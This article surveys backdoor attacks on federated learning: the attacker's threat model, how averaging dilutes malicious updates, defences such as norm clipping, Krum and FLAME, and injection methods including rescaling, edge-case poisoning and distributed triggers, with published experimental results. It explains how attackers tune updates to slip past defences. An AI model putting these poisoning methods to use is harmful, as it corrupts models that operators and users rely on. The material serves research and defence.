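# Backdoor attacks on federated learning: the threat model and the ways a backdoor is injected

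## Federated learning and backdoors: what the reader needs to know

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends out a shared model, each participant (a "client") improves it on its own data, and the server merges the improvements. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type is excellent training data for a keyboard that predicts the next word, but few people would want to upload it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses, including Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and joint projects in which hospitals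 train on medical records or banks train fraud detectors.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose on inputs that carry a certain feature, called the trigger. Federated learning gives attackers an unusual opportunity to plant a backdoor, because whoever controls a client contributes directly to the shared model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

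### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks n clients at random from those that qualify. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each selected client downloads the current global model, G_t, and a training program.
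3. The client runs the program on its own data and ends up with a local model, L_i.
4. The server collects the updates. A client's update is the difference between the two models, u_i = L_i − G_t. Once enough clients have reported, the server may drop the stragglers.
5. The server adds a share of the updates to G_t. The result is G_(t+1), and the next round begins.

In step 3 the client normally uses stochastic gradient descent. The program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, measures the error of the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. McMahan and colleagues cut communication rounds 10- to 100-fold by having each client take many of these steps before reporting back, instead of one as in earlier schemes.

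Every client in a round starts from the same G_t (step 2), which matters because averaging neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit recognisers that had started from different random weights, and the result was poor. When the two recognisers had the same starting weights, their average was better than either one.

Let N be the total number of clients and η the server's learning rate. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, use a rule for step 5 that amounts to this:

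G_(t+1) = G_t + (η/N) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

The learning rate η sets how far one round moves the global model. If η = N/n, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/n, and the new global model is exactly the average of the n local models. A smaller η moves it only part of the way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task has 100 clients, 10 of them selected per round, and η = 1, so each round moves the model a tenth of the way to the average. Their word-prediction task has about 80,000 clients, 100 selected per round, and η = 800, so each round moves it all the way. In both tasks, a single client's update enters the global model at one hundredth of its size, and an attacker first has to overcome this dilution.

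A common variant gives more weight to clients with more data, as the original algorithm did. If client i holds d_i examples and the selected clients together hold D, the rule becomes:

G_(t+1) = G_t + (ηn/N) × (d_1 u_1 + d_2 u_2 + … + d_n u_n)/D

With equal amounts of data, the weighted form reduces to the first formula. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) uses the weighted form, but its "server learning rate" is the whole factor ηn/N, so a rate of 1 in its experiments means full averaging. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a compromised client can gain influence under this weighting by lying about the size of its dataset.

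Researchers have proposed many other ways of combining updates. Federated averaging is still the most widely used, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025).

### What the server cannot see

The training examples never leave the client, so the server cannot check them for tampering, and it cannot observe the training either. It sends out a program and relies on the client to run it; the frameworks that Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered do not verify that the client did so. The server gets back only a long list of numbers, with no proof of how the client produced them.

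Even that list can reveal private information. In a keyboard model, each word in the vocabulary typically has its own weights, which change only if the word occurs in the client's data. Anyone who can read the update can therefore tell which words the user typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol to prevent this, called secure aggregation, in which the server learns the sum of the updates and nothing more about any single one.

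In the protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and share the mask 40, the server receives 43 and −35, and adds them to get 8. The real protocol uses modular arithmetic, which makes each masked value look uniformly random. Phones often drop out halfway, and a missing phone would leave its partners' masks in the sum. Each client therefore gives the others encrypted fragments of its secrets, which the server can use to rebuild the masks if that client drops out. A second mask, private to each client, stops the server from exposing a client's update by falsely declaring that client missing. For about a thousand clients and a million weights, the protocol uses 1.73 times the traffic of a plain upload.

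Bonawitz and colleagues designed the protocol to stop the server from seeing individual clients' updates, and assumed in their analysis that clients follow the rules. The protocol hides a dishonest client's update just as it hides everyone else's, so the server cannot identify and reject a single odd update or trace a corrupted sum back to the client responsible.

Google has recently changed this division of labour for Gboard. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones no longer compute updates. They upload encrypted training data, and all training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that hide data from the operator and can prove which program is running. Daly and colleagues do not analyse backdoors, but a compromised phone in such a system would choose only the data it uploads and would never handle an update. Attacks that tamper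 with updates therefore apply to the older arrangement, in which clients do the training.

### Different data, different kinds of client

Much of statistics assumes that data are IID, "independent and identically distributed", as if every client had drawn its examples from one well-shuffled pile. Clients' data in federated learning are non-IID. Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways in which they differ:

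- Labels occur at different rates. Pictures of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.
- Inputs differ in style. Two people write the same word with a different slant.
- One label covers different-looking things. Parked cars have snow on them in some regions only.
- One input calls for different labels. The likely next word in a sentence varies with the person and the region.
- Some clients simply hold far more data than others.

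The mix also changes with the time of day, since phones tend to qualify for training at night, local time. Most experiments reproduce only part of this. Researchers usually divide an existing dataset unevenly by label, but Avent and colleagues expect real data to combine all these effects.

Honest updates differ from one another, so an unusual update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with unusual photographs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server has to accept such updates by design, because learning from diverse data is the reason for using federated learning.

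The type of clients matters as much as the data they hold. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, which run on phones and similar devices, from cross-silo systems, which link institutions.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other consumer devices | Hospitals, banks, separate data centres |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
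| Availability | A fraction at any moment | Almost always |
| Participation | Probably once per training task | Possibly every round |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | Each client has a name or identity |

A typical cross-device task involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds. Google's older system was at the upper end of this range. Daly and colleagues report a Japanese language model trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed, each a little over twice on average. An attacker with one phone would therefore take part in very few rounds, whereas an attacker inside one hospital in a group of ten might take part in every round.

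### What counts as a backdoor

In the standard image example, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a classifier labels green cars as birds but labels everything else, including other cars, correctly. For text, Sun and colleagues imagine a phone keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The attacker needs the model to work normally on other inputs, because a model that made mistakes everywhere would soon attract attention. Three methods of injection recur in the literature: training on data that contains the trigger, rescaling the malicious update, and editing weights directly.

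Triggers come in two main kinds. An artificial trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small patch of pixels in the corner of an image. It works only if the attacker can alter the digital input at the moment of use. A semantic trigger is a property of the scene or sentence itself, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the file. It may occur naturally, like the colour of a car, and then other people's photographs also activate the backdoor without any action by the attacker. It may also be an object that only the attacker has. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as the administrator.

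Backdoors differ from untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to perform badly in general. An operator who tests a model poisoned that way can notice the drop in accuracy. A backdoored model passes the same test because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

Backdoors also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an untouched model gets them wrong. An adversarial example exploits the model's existing boundaries between categories, whereas a backdoor moves those boundaries during training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to corrupt the training as well as alter the input, when altering the input alone would have been enough. Gao and colleagues see more value in such triggers. An attacker usually has to compute a new adversarial alteration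 for each input, while a trigger can be any pattern the attacker likes, works on every input, and is more robust to changes of angle and lighting. The disagreement concerns only artificial triggers. With a natural semantic trigger, the attacker does nothing at the moment of use, and adversarial examples have no equivalent.

### Two measures of success

Experimenters report the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoor accuracy, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and leaves clean accuracy close to that of a model trained without an attack.

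Clean accuracy and attack success are hard to interpret without a baseline. Next-word predictors are right only about 20% of the time at best, so a clean accuracy of 19% may not indicate any damage. For attack success, if the target is "bird" and the experimenter stamps the trigger on every image in a test set of ten equally common categories, a model with no backdoor will score around 10% by recognising the birds. Semantic triggers are harder to test because natural examples can be scarce. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted only 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the attacker needs most of them for training.

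### The main families of defence

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a bound M to length M. The server often then adds a little random noise to blur any precise change that remains. Sun and colleagues took both steps from differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one contributor, but they added less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would need.

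Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of a few extreme updates. Krum, from Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. The trimmed mean, studied in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), drops the largest and smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. Bulyan selects updates by a rule such as Krum and then trims them weight by weight. The proof for Krum assumes that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution, which is not true when clients hold non-IID data.

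FLAME and DeepSight are two methods that cluster and filter updates. FLAME groups updates by direction, discards those outside the main group, clips the rest to a bound that adapts each round, and adds noise. DeepSight examines each update for signs of the data used to train it, such as an unusually narrow set of labels, and removes clusters made up mostly of suspicious updates.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor after training, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on trusted data or by pruning it (deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs). Fine-tuning at the server requires clean data there, but federated learning is largely meant to avoid collecting data on a server.

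Certified smoothing makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and takes the majority answer. This makes it possible to prove that malicious changes below a certain size could not have altered a given prediction. More noise can extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

Secure aggregation interferes with several of these defenses because it hides individual updates from the server. Krum, the trimmed mean, FLAME and DeepSight all need to compare those updates. Clients could clip their own updates, but a malicious client would skip this step. Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a client show that its update is within the bound without revealing the update. When they wrote in 2019, making such proofs efficient enough was still a research problem.

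## What repeated rounds let a malicious client do

Most research on federated backdoors uses the threat model that Bagdasaryan and colleagues set out in 2018. Their attacker controls one or a few clients, such as smartphones on which malware has taken over the learning software. *CARVY-FL* (2026) mentions that the attacker can also enrol fake clients instead of compromising existing ones.

### What the attacker controls

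On each client it holds, the attacker has four powers:

1. It chooses the training data.
2. It controls the training, including settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.
3. It can change the weights of the trained model before submitting it.
4. It can change its methods from one round to the next.

The attacker does not control the server's rule for combining updates, or the honest clients, which train correctly on their own data. The attacker that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe fully controls training on only a few of the many clients, whereas an attacker in conventional data poisoning supplies a significant fraction of the training data but has no control over how training runs.

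This description has barely changed since. *FAROS* (2026) gives the attacker the same control over local data and training, with the same limits, but also assumes that honest clients are the majority in every round.

Researchers differ more on what the attacker knows about the server's defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the anomaly detector, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold up even against someone who knows how it works. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clipping bound. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, assumes that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) assumes the same, although its attacker does know the honest clients' training settings,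 because the server broadcasts them. A defence can look stronger against an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule than it would against a better-informed one.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the backdoor to last, but they count an attack as successful even if it sometimes fails, as long as the global model has a high attack success rate for at least one round. They compare backdoors to other security holes, which are dangerous even if they don't work every time and are eventually patched.

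### Knowledge, access and timing

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked in *Back to the Drawing Board* which attackers a commercial federated system would really face. They studied untargeted poisoning, but their classification of attackers by objective, knowledge and capabilities also works for backdoors.

An attack can violate integrity, where a doctored input slips through while the service runs normally, or availability, where the service fails on unmodified inputs. It may affect a few inputs or nearly all, and may aim for one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. A backdoor with an artificial trigger violates integrity, because only someone who adds the trigger gets the wrong answer. A semantic backdoor such as the one for green cars may also violate availability, because ordinary users get wrong answers too.

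Attackers differ in what they know about the model and the data. An attacker may see the global model's weights and predictions, or nothing of the model. It could in principle also see every client's data, but Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this impractical and assume that it sees only the data on the clients it controls.

What an attacker can do depends partly on its access to the device. Some attackers break into the client's software and write the update themselves. Others can only tamper with the data and must leave the training to the genuine program, which restricts the updates they can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this restriction with the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. No choice of training examples will make the genuine program produce a gradient of 50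 for this function, but an attacker who writes the update can enter any number.

Finally, an attacker may poison its clients once, before training starts, or keep poisoning them and adapt as training goes on.

Knowledge of the model, access and timing have two settings each, which makes eight combinations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two of them practical:

- data poisoning, carried out once, by an attacker who cannot see the model
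- model poisoning, carried out repeatedly, by an attacker who can see it

Three arguments rule out the remaining kinds of attacker. Breaking into a client's software reveals the model, so no attacker poisons the model without seeing it. An attacker who has gone to the trouble of breaking in has no reason to alter only the data or to attack only once. An attacker who cannot see the model cannot adapt the attack to it.

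The last step is less convincing for backdoors than for untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the model in use on a phone is not the one in training, so querying it reveals nothing about the current state of training. But if the operator eventually releases the trained model, a backdoor attacker can try the trigger on it and learn whether the poisoning has worked so far. "Once" refers to the attacker's decision about the data. A client with poisoned data trains on them every time the server selects it, so tampering once can send many poisoned updates to the server.

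### What the loop gives the attacker

In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) say that the repeated exchange between server and clients makes backdoor attacks possible, and it helps the attacker in several ways.

A malicious client in federated learning can influence the global model's weights directly, because the server adds the client's update to them. In centralised training, poisoned examples can affect a model only through the operator's own training run. In model replacement, the attacker uses this direct access by choosing the weights it wants the global model to have and working backwards to an update that would produce them.

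The attacker also receives the current global model whenever the server selects one of its clients. It can test this model on triggered inputs to see how much of an earlier backdoor has survived. It can also start its next round of training from this model, so it does not have to guess its parameters.

A malicious client can learn more by comparing two copies of the global model. Fang and Chen's attack alters the weights that matter least to the normal task, but computing each weight's importance properly would require all the clients' data. The attacker instead estimates it from how much the weight changed between two global models. The client keeps its last copy until the server selects it again, so the difference may cover many rounds of other clients' training.

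Some attacks assume more frequent feedback than this. *POLAR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to attack a model layer by layer. It assumes that the attacker controls less than 10% of the clients and receives the global model in every round. If the server sends the model only to selected clients, the attacker needs at least one client selected in every round. If the attacker holds 10 of 100 clients and the server selects 10 at random each round, at least one of the attacker's clients is selected in only 67% of rounds.

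Finally, the attacker has repeated chances. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that training continues after a model converges, the point at which further rounds no longer improve it much. Clients keep updating the model while it is in use, so a malicious client may get a turn at any point in the model's lifetime. But if there are many clients, random selection may give the malicious client only one turn, as *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) observes.

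Several malicious clients can also take turns. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, where the clients need not participate in the same round. One client might plant a backdoor and another restore it fifty rounds later. A defence that only compares updates within a round would not compare these two clients' updates.

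Taking part in several rounds helps an attacker more if operators release only some of the models they train. A backdoor that survives for one round meets Bagdasaryan and colleagues' standard for success, but it reaches users only if the operator releases that round's model. An attacker who can take part again is more likely to have a working backdoor in a model that is released.

The loop also hinders the attacker. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes backdooring a federated model as harder than backdooring a centralised one, because the attacker does not know how the server will aggregate the updates or when it will select a malicious client. Averaging also dilutes the attacker's updates, and later updates from honest clients may overwrite them.

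### Dilution by averaging

Take N = 100 and η = 1, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image task. The attacker trains a backdoored model X and submits the plain update X − G_t. The server multiplies it by η/N = 1/100. Leaving aside the other clients' updates, the new global model is:

G_(t+1) = G_t + 0.01 × (X − G_t)

The global model has moved 1% of the way to the attacker's model. If the attacker kept aiming at the same X and no other client moved the model back, each contribution would shrink the remaining distance by 1%. Getting halfway would take 69 contributions, since 0.99^69 is about 0.5. With 10 clients selected per round, a single attacker is selected once in ten rounds on average, so this would take about 690 rounds.

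Distance in weights is only a rough guide to behaviour, because a model halfway to X need not have half of X's attack success rate. But experiments confirm the basic problem. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked converged image classifiers on four datasets, using eight differently shaped triggers. After one unscaled malicious update, the average attack success rate ranged from 0.07% to 2.7% across the datasets. When they multiplied the update by 100, the rate was about 99% or higher on all four.

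Repetition also overcame the dilution. When one attacker took part in all 200 rounds without rescaling its updates, the average success rate was 86% on CIFAR-10 and between 94% and 99% on the other datasets. But these experiments had 100 clients and selected 10 per round, so random selection would have included the attacker in only about 20 of the 200 rounds. The result therefore applies better to a consortium of hospitals, where every member may take part in every round, than to a network of phones.

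### Overwriting by honest clients

Honest clients keep training on clean data, and their updates can erase the backdoor even if no one has noticed it. Neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they train only on a new one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors injected very early disappeared quickly. At that stage the clients are all learning the same common patterns, so their combined update is large and changes the weights that hold the backdoor. Near convergence, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data and largely cancel out, so the backdoor stays mostly intact.

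Lachnit and Karame describe the contest with a simple model. Let ε be the fraction of clients that are malicious, and let them train with a learning rate β times that of the honest clients. Each step of the global model is then a weighted mix, with weight ε on the malicious direction and 1 − ε on the honest one. If the two gradients are equally long and point in exactly opposite directions, the global model moves the attacker's way only if:

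ε × β > 1 − ε

β has to exceed 9 if 10% of clients are malicious, 99 if 1% are, and 9,999 if 0.01% are. This is the worst case for the attacker. In practice, the honest and malicious directions conflict in only some dimensions, and the attacker may be able to use the others to inject a backdoor.

A higher learning rate on honest clients can also weaken a backdoor. Lachnit and Karame tested four recent attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients, 10 selected per round and 10% of them malicious. They raised the honest learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 and compared the highest success rate each attack could reach with any malicious learning rate. It fell by 52 percentage points for Chameleon, 41 for DarkFed and 32 for FCBA, but by only 4 for A3FL, which repeatedly adjusts its trigger to suit the changing global model. After the attack ended, however, the higher honest rate cut A3FL's success by 28 points.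 Too high a rate can interfere with training on the main task, but clean accuracy at 0.2 was similar to that at 0.05.

The server's step size affects both dilution and overwriting. Dao and colleagues varied how far the server moves the global model towards the average of the local models in each round. Larger steps gave every update more weight, so a fixed-pattern backdoor was more successful during the attack but faded faster under the honest updates that followed. With steps a tenth of the way to the average, the backdoor took longer to establish and longer to fade. Dao and colleagues recommend moving 0.4 to 0.6 of the way.

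### How often the server selects an attacker

If the server selects n = 10 of N = 100 clients at random each round, a single attacker has a 10% chance of being selected in any given round. Over 20 rounds, its chance of being selected at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Phone networks are much larger. Sun and colleagues suggest 10 million devices or more, with 100 to 1,000 selected per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues regard 0.01% as roughly the largest share of devices that an attacker could realistically break into. If an attacker controls that share of 10 million phones, or 1,000 phones, and the server selects 1,000 devices per round, each round contains 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 malicious clients on average. The chance of selecting at least one is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, in a single round and 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, over 20 rounds.

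| | 1 attacker among 100 clients | 1,000 attackers among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Clients selected per round | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a malicious client in a given round | 10% | 9.5% |
| Chance of at least one in 20 rounds | 88% | 86% |
| Average number of malicious updates in 20 rounds | 2 | 2 |
| Total number of updates in 20 rounds | 200 | 20,000 |
| Malicious share of all updates | 1% | 0.01% |

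The attacker takes part in rounds about equally often in the two systems, but each of its updates has less weight in the larger one. If the server moves the global model all the way to the average, one unscaled update accounts for a tenth of the change in the small system and a thousandth in the large one. A simulation with 100 clients can therefore reproduce how often an attacker appears in a phone network while greatly overstating the effect of each unscaled update.

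A person with a single phone in the large system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking part in each round. Over 3,000 rounds, the length of the Japanese keyboard training that Daly and colleagues reported, the chance of taking part at least once is 26%.

These calculations assume that every client is equally likely to be selected. An attacker who keeps their phones idle, charging and on wi-fi all day would be selected more often than calculated.

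### Two ways to model participation

Experimenters must choose when their simulated attacker takes part. Under random sampling, they mark a fixed set of clients as malicious and let the server sample from all clients. The number of attackers then varies from round to round, following the hypergeometric distribution because the server draws without replacement. Under a fixed-frequency attack, exactly one attacker takes part every f rounds.

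Sun and colleagues match the two by setting

f = 1/(ε × n)

so that both produce the same average number of malicious updates. In their experiments the server selects 30 clients per round. If 3.3% of clients are malicious, the attacker appears in every round, and if 0.33% are, it appears in every tenth. Both systems in the table above have ε × n = 0.1, so a fixed-frequency model would treat them identically, as one attack every ten rounds.

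Random sampling and fixed-frequency attacks can average the same number of attackers per round, but random sampling makes the timing irregular. If 3.3% of clients are malicious and each round selects 30, over a third of rounds have no attacker and about a quarter have two or more. If attacks occur once every ten rounds on average, about 12% of the gaps between them last more than 20 rounds, which gives honest clients longer to overwrite the backdoor. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that the two attack models behaved similarly, with fixed-frequency attacks slightly more effective. They used fixed frequency for most of their analysis because it favours the attacker and makes it easy to see which rounds are attacked.

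*Get Rid Of Your Trail* (2023) treats continuous selection, where the attacker takes part in every round, as a separate model. Continuous selection is the fixed-frequency attack with f = 1, and it is common. Lachnit and Karame tabulated the settings of 15 published attacks. Eight used a fixed pool of malicious clients and seven used a fixed frequency, and four of these seven put an attacker in every round. In three of the fixed-pool papers, the server selected all clients in each round, so attackers took part in every round there too. The attacks lasted from one round to the whole of training.

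Sun and colleagues' formula can also be used to estimate how many clients an attacker must control for a continuous attack. If the server selects 10 clients per round, the attacker must control 10% of all clients to average one malicious client per round. In the system with 10 million phones and 1,000 selected per round, the attacker must control 10,000 phones, and 37% of rounds would still include none of them.

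Fang and Chen reject guaranteed selection as unrealistic and choose clients at random. However, 4 of their 20 clients are malicious, and Lachnit and Karame list 10 clients per round for this attack, so at least one attacker is present in about 96% of rounds. Random sampling from a small population with many attackers is hardly different from continuous participation.

The way clients are selected can change which attack looks better. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger. In the original image experiments, all of these clients took part in every round of a repeated attack, and DBA reportedly beat a single attacker with the full trigger. Dao and colleagues instead let the server select clients at random. On CIFAR-10, DBA then reached 38% success near the end of the attack, against 58% for an ordinary fixed trigger with the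 same number of pixels. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it reached 0.2% against 65%. DBA did better when Dao and colleagues restored participation conditions like the original ones.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, found a further problem with the original comparison of four attackers with one. In their version of DBA's experiment on CIFAR-10, attackers submitted rescaled updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A single attacker who submitted in all four rounds came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers who submitted in one round each, with the full trigger used in both cases. Lian and colleagues conclude that an attack's exposure depends on the sequence of malicious updates that reach the server. The fraction of malicious clients, which most papers report, does not determine that sequence.

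### Three places to inject the backdoor

A malicious client selected for a round can inject a backdoor at different points in its work. It can train on triggered data, rescale its update, or change the model's weights directly. Fang and Chen use direct weight changes in their attack and contrast this with the traditional approach, which trains on triggered data and then rescales the update.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Access needed |
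|---|---|---|
| Training on triggered data | The examples that the client learns from | The data, if the normal training program stays in place |
| Rescaling | The size of the update, from u_i to γu_i | The client's software |
| Weight editing | Selected weights or layers of the local model L_i | The client's software |

When training on triggered data, the attacker adds the trigger to some examples and gives them the label it wants, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to connect the trigger to that label. Rescaling happens after training and multiplies every number in the update by the same factor, which changes the update's length but not its direction. Weight editing changes particular weights by a rule instead of through training.

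The boundary between data poisoning and model poisoning runs through the first method. In Fang and Chen's general description of such attacks, the client minimises a sum of three terms:

error on clean data + λ × error on triggered data + α × (squared distance between L_i and G_t)

The coefficients λ and α weight the second and third terms. An attacker who can only tamper with the data can approximate the first two terms by mixing clean and triggered examples. The third term keeps the local model close to the global one, so that the update looks less suspicious. The standard training program does not include this term, so an attacker who adds it has moved from data poisoning to model poisoning, even though the attacker still only trains the model.

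Real attacks combine the methods. Model replacement trains on triggered data and then rescales the result. Fang and Chen's attack flips the signs of a small share of the weights, typically 1%, so that the network reacts more strongly to the trigger. Flipping doesn't determine which label the network gives, so the attack then trains on triggered data.

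## Experiments on training with triggered data

Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated training on triggered data as a weak baseline to compare with model replacement, because averaging dilutes the unscaled update. Later attackers made it more effective by choosing rarer inputs or tuning the trigger to the model.

### The loss that the attacker minimises

Fang and Chen's loss is the sum of the error on clean data, λ times the error on triggered data, and α times the squared length of the client's update. The error is normally cross-entropy, which for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the labelled answer. Suppose the attacker relabels a triggered picture of an aeroplane as "truck". The error on this picture is 4.6 for a clean model that gives "truck" a probability of 1%, and 0.01 for a backdoored model that gives it 99%.

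The clean term keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, including aeroplanes that lack the trigger. Without the clean term, the model could reduce the second term by classifying every input as a truck.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two tasks. An attacker who controls only the data can set λ indirectly, through the proportion of triggered examples, because the genuine training program minimises the average error over a batch. If a fraction q of the batch carries the trigger, the average is (1 − q) times the clean error plus q times the triggered error, which is equivalent to λ = q/(1 − q). A batch with 20 triggered examples out of 64 gives λ of about 0.45, and an equal mix gives λ = 1.

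If the distance weight α is too large, the local model stays so close to G_t that it never learns the backdoor, and if α is too small, the update stands out. Some attackers use projection instead of a penalty. They choose a maximum length δ and shrink the update back to δ whenever it grows longer during training. With δ = 2, an update of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its size. Norm clipping at the server scales updates the same way, but only once, after training has finished, whereas an attacker who projects during training can keep looking for the best backdoor within the limit.

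A pure data poisoner cannot project its update, add the penalty, raise the learning rate or train for more passes, but it has some indirect influence on the update's length. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, found that clients with more examples moved further from the global model in one round, so a poisoner could lengthen its update by enlarging its dataset.

### Rare inputs that honest clients seldom hold

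Honest clients erase a backdoor fastest when their own data contradict it. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that almost no honest client has. They call these edge cases and define them as inputs whose probability under the normal data distribution is at most some small p. These inputs are themselves the trigger, so the backdoor is semantic.

The attacker can check that a candidate is rare by running ordinary examples through a trained model, recording the activity of its second-to-last layer, and fitting a statistical model to the results. Candidates that the statistical model assigns a low density are edge cases. By this measure, digits that Swedish priests wrote in nineteenth- and twentieth-century church records are much rarer than those in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

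The experiments covered five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | Southwest Airlines planes become "truck" |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | Sevens from the Swedish records become "1" |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | People in traditional Cretan costume get an unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | Positive tweets about the director Yorgos Lanthimos become "negative" |
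| Next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | Sentences about Athens end in an unflattering word |

The attacker needed few examples. For the aeroplanes, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs, set aside 49 for testing, and rotated the other 196 to obtain 784 training images. For the digits, the attacker mixed 66 Swedish sevens with 100 ordinary images.

The attack was weak when the training data contained too few edge cases, which Wang and colleagues offer as an explanation for the poor results of data poisoning in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, the attack was also weak when the training data contained only edge cases. Training only on edge cases also produced large updates, which some defences reject.

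Wang and colleagues then compared an attacker who only poisons data with one who also projects the update onto a norm bound. In these tests, one attacker took part every ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, norm clipping and RFA, which replaces the average with a geometric median, slowed the data-only attack but did not stop it, because the attacker could add a little of the backdoor each time it took part. Krum and Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest, stopped the attack because the norms of the poisoned updates were too large. On the tweets, the data-only attack got past Multi-Krum but not Krum.

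With projection, the attack passed every defence in the comparison. The attacker had to tune the limit δ to the defence, because a value that satisfied norm clipping was too loose for Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA. Krum even helped the attacker, since it keeps only one update. Whenever it picks the malicious one, the attacker's model becomes the global model without being averaged with other updates. Wang and colleagues also tried combining projection with rescaling, except under Krum, where rescaling would have been redundant.

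The attack depends on honest clients not having the edge cases. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave some of the edge cases, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest clients held a larger share of these examples. It was still fairly strong when they held half, but much weaker when they held 90%. Real systems probably fall somewhere in this range. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, but users of a real photo app would upload some.

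Defences that reject unusual updates also reject honest clients whose data is unusual. Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest planes to ten honest clients and counted how often the server accepted each client's update. Krum never accepted an update from any of the ten, and Multi-Krum accepted them only when several of these clients appeared in the same round. A model trained with these defences would resist the backdoor but would also learn little about Southwest planes.

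Narrower image classifiers and smaller language models were harder to backdoor, but they also did worse on the main task.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

Xie, Huang and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) in 2020. In the image version, the full trigger is four short horizontal bars in the top left corner. Four clients each add one bar to their images, and the attacker later presents all four bars together. Xie and colleagues reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack by one client with the full trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and DBA became a standard test for defences.

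In the comparison, DBA splits the trigger but also uses four attackers instead of one, who together submit more poisoned updates. A higher success rate could come from either change. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels but not the number of attackers. Their appendix experiment with equal numbers of injections gave mixed results, and they noted that it was not fully fair either.

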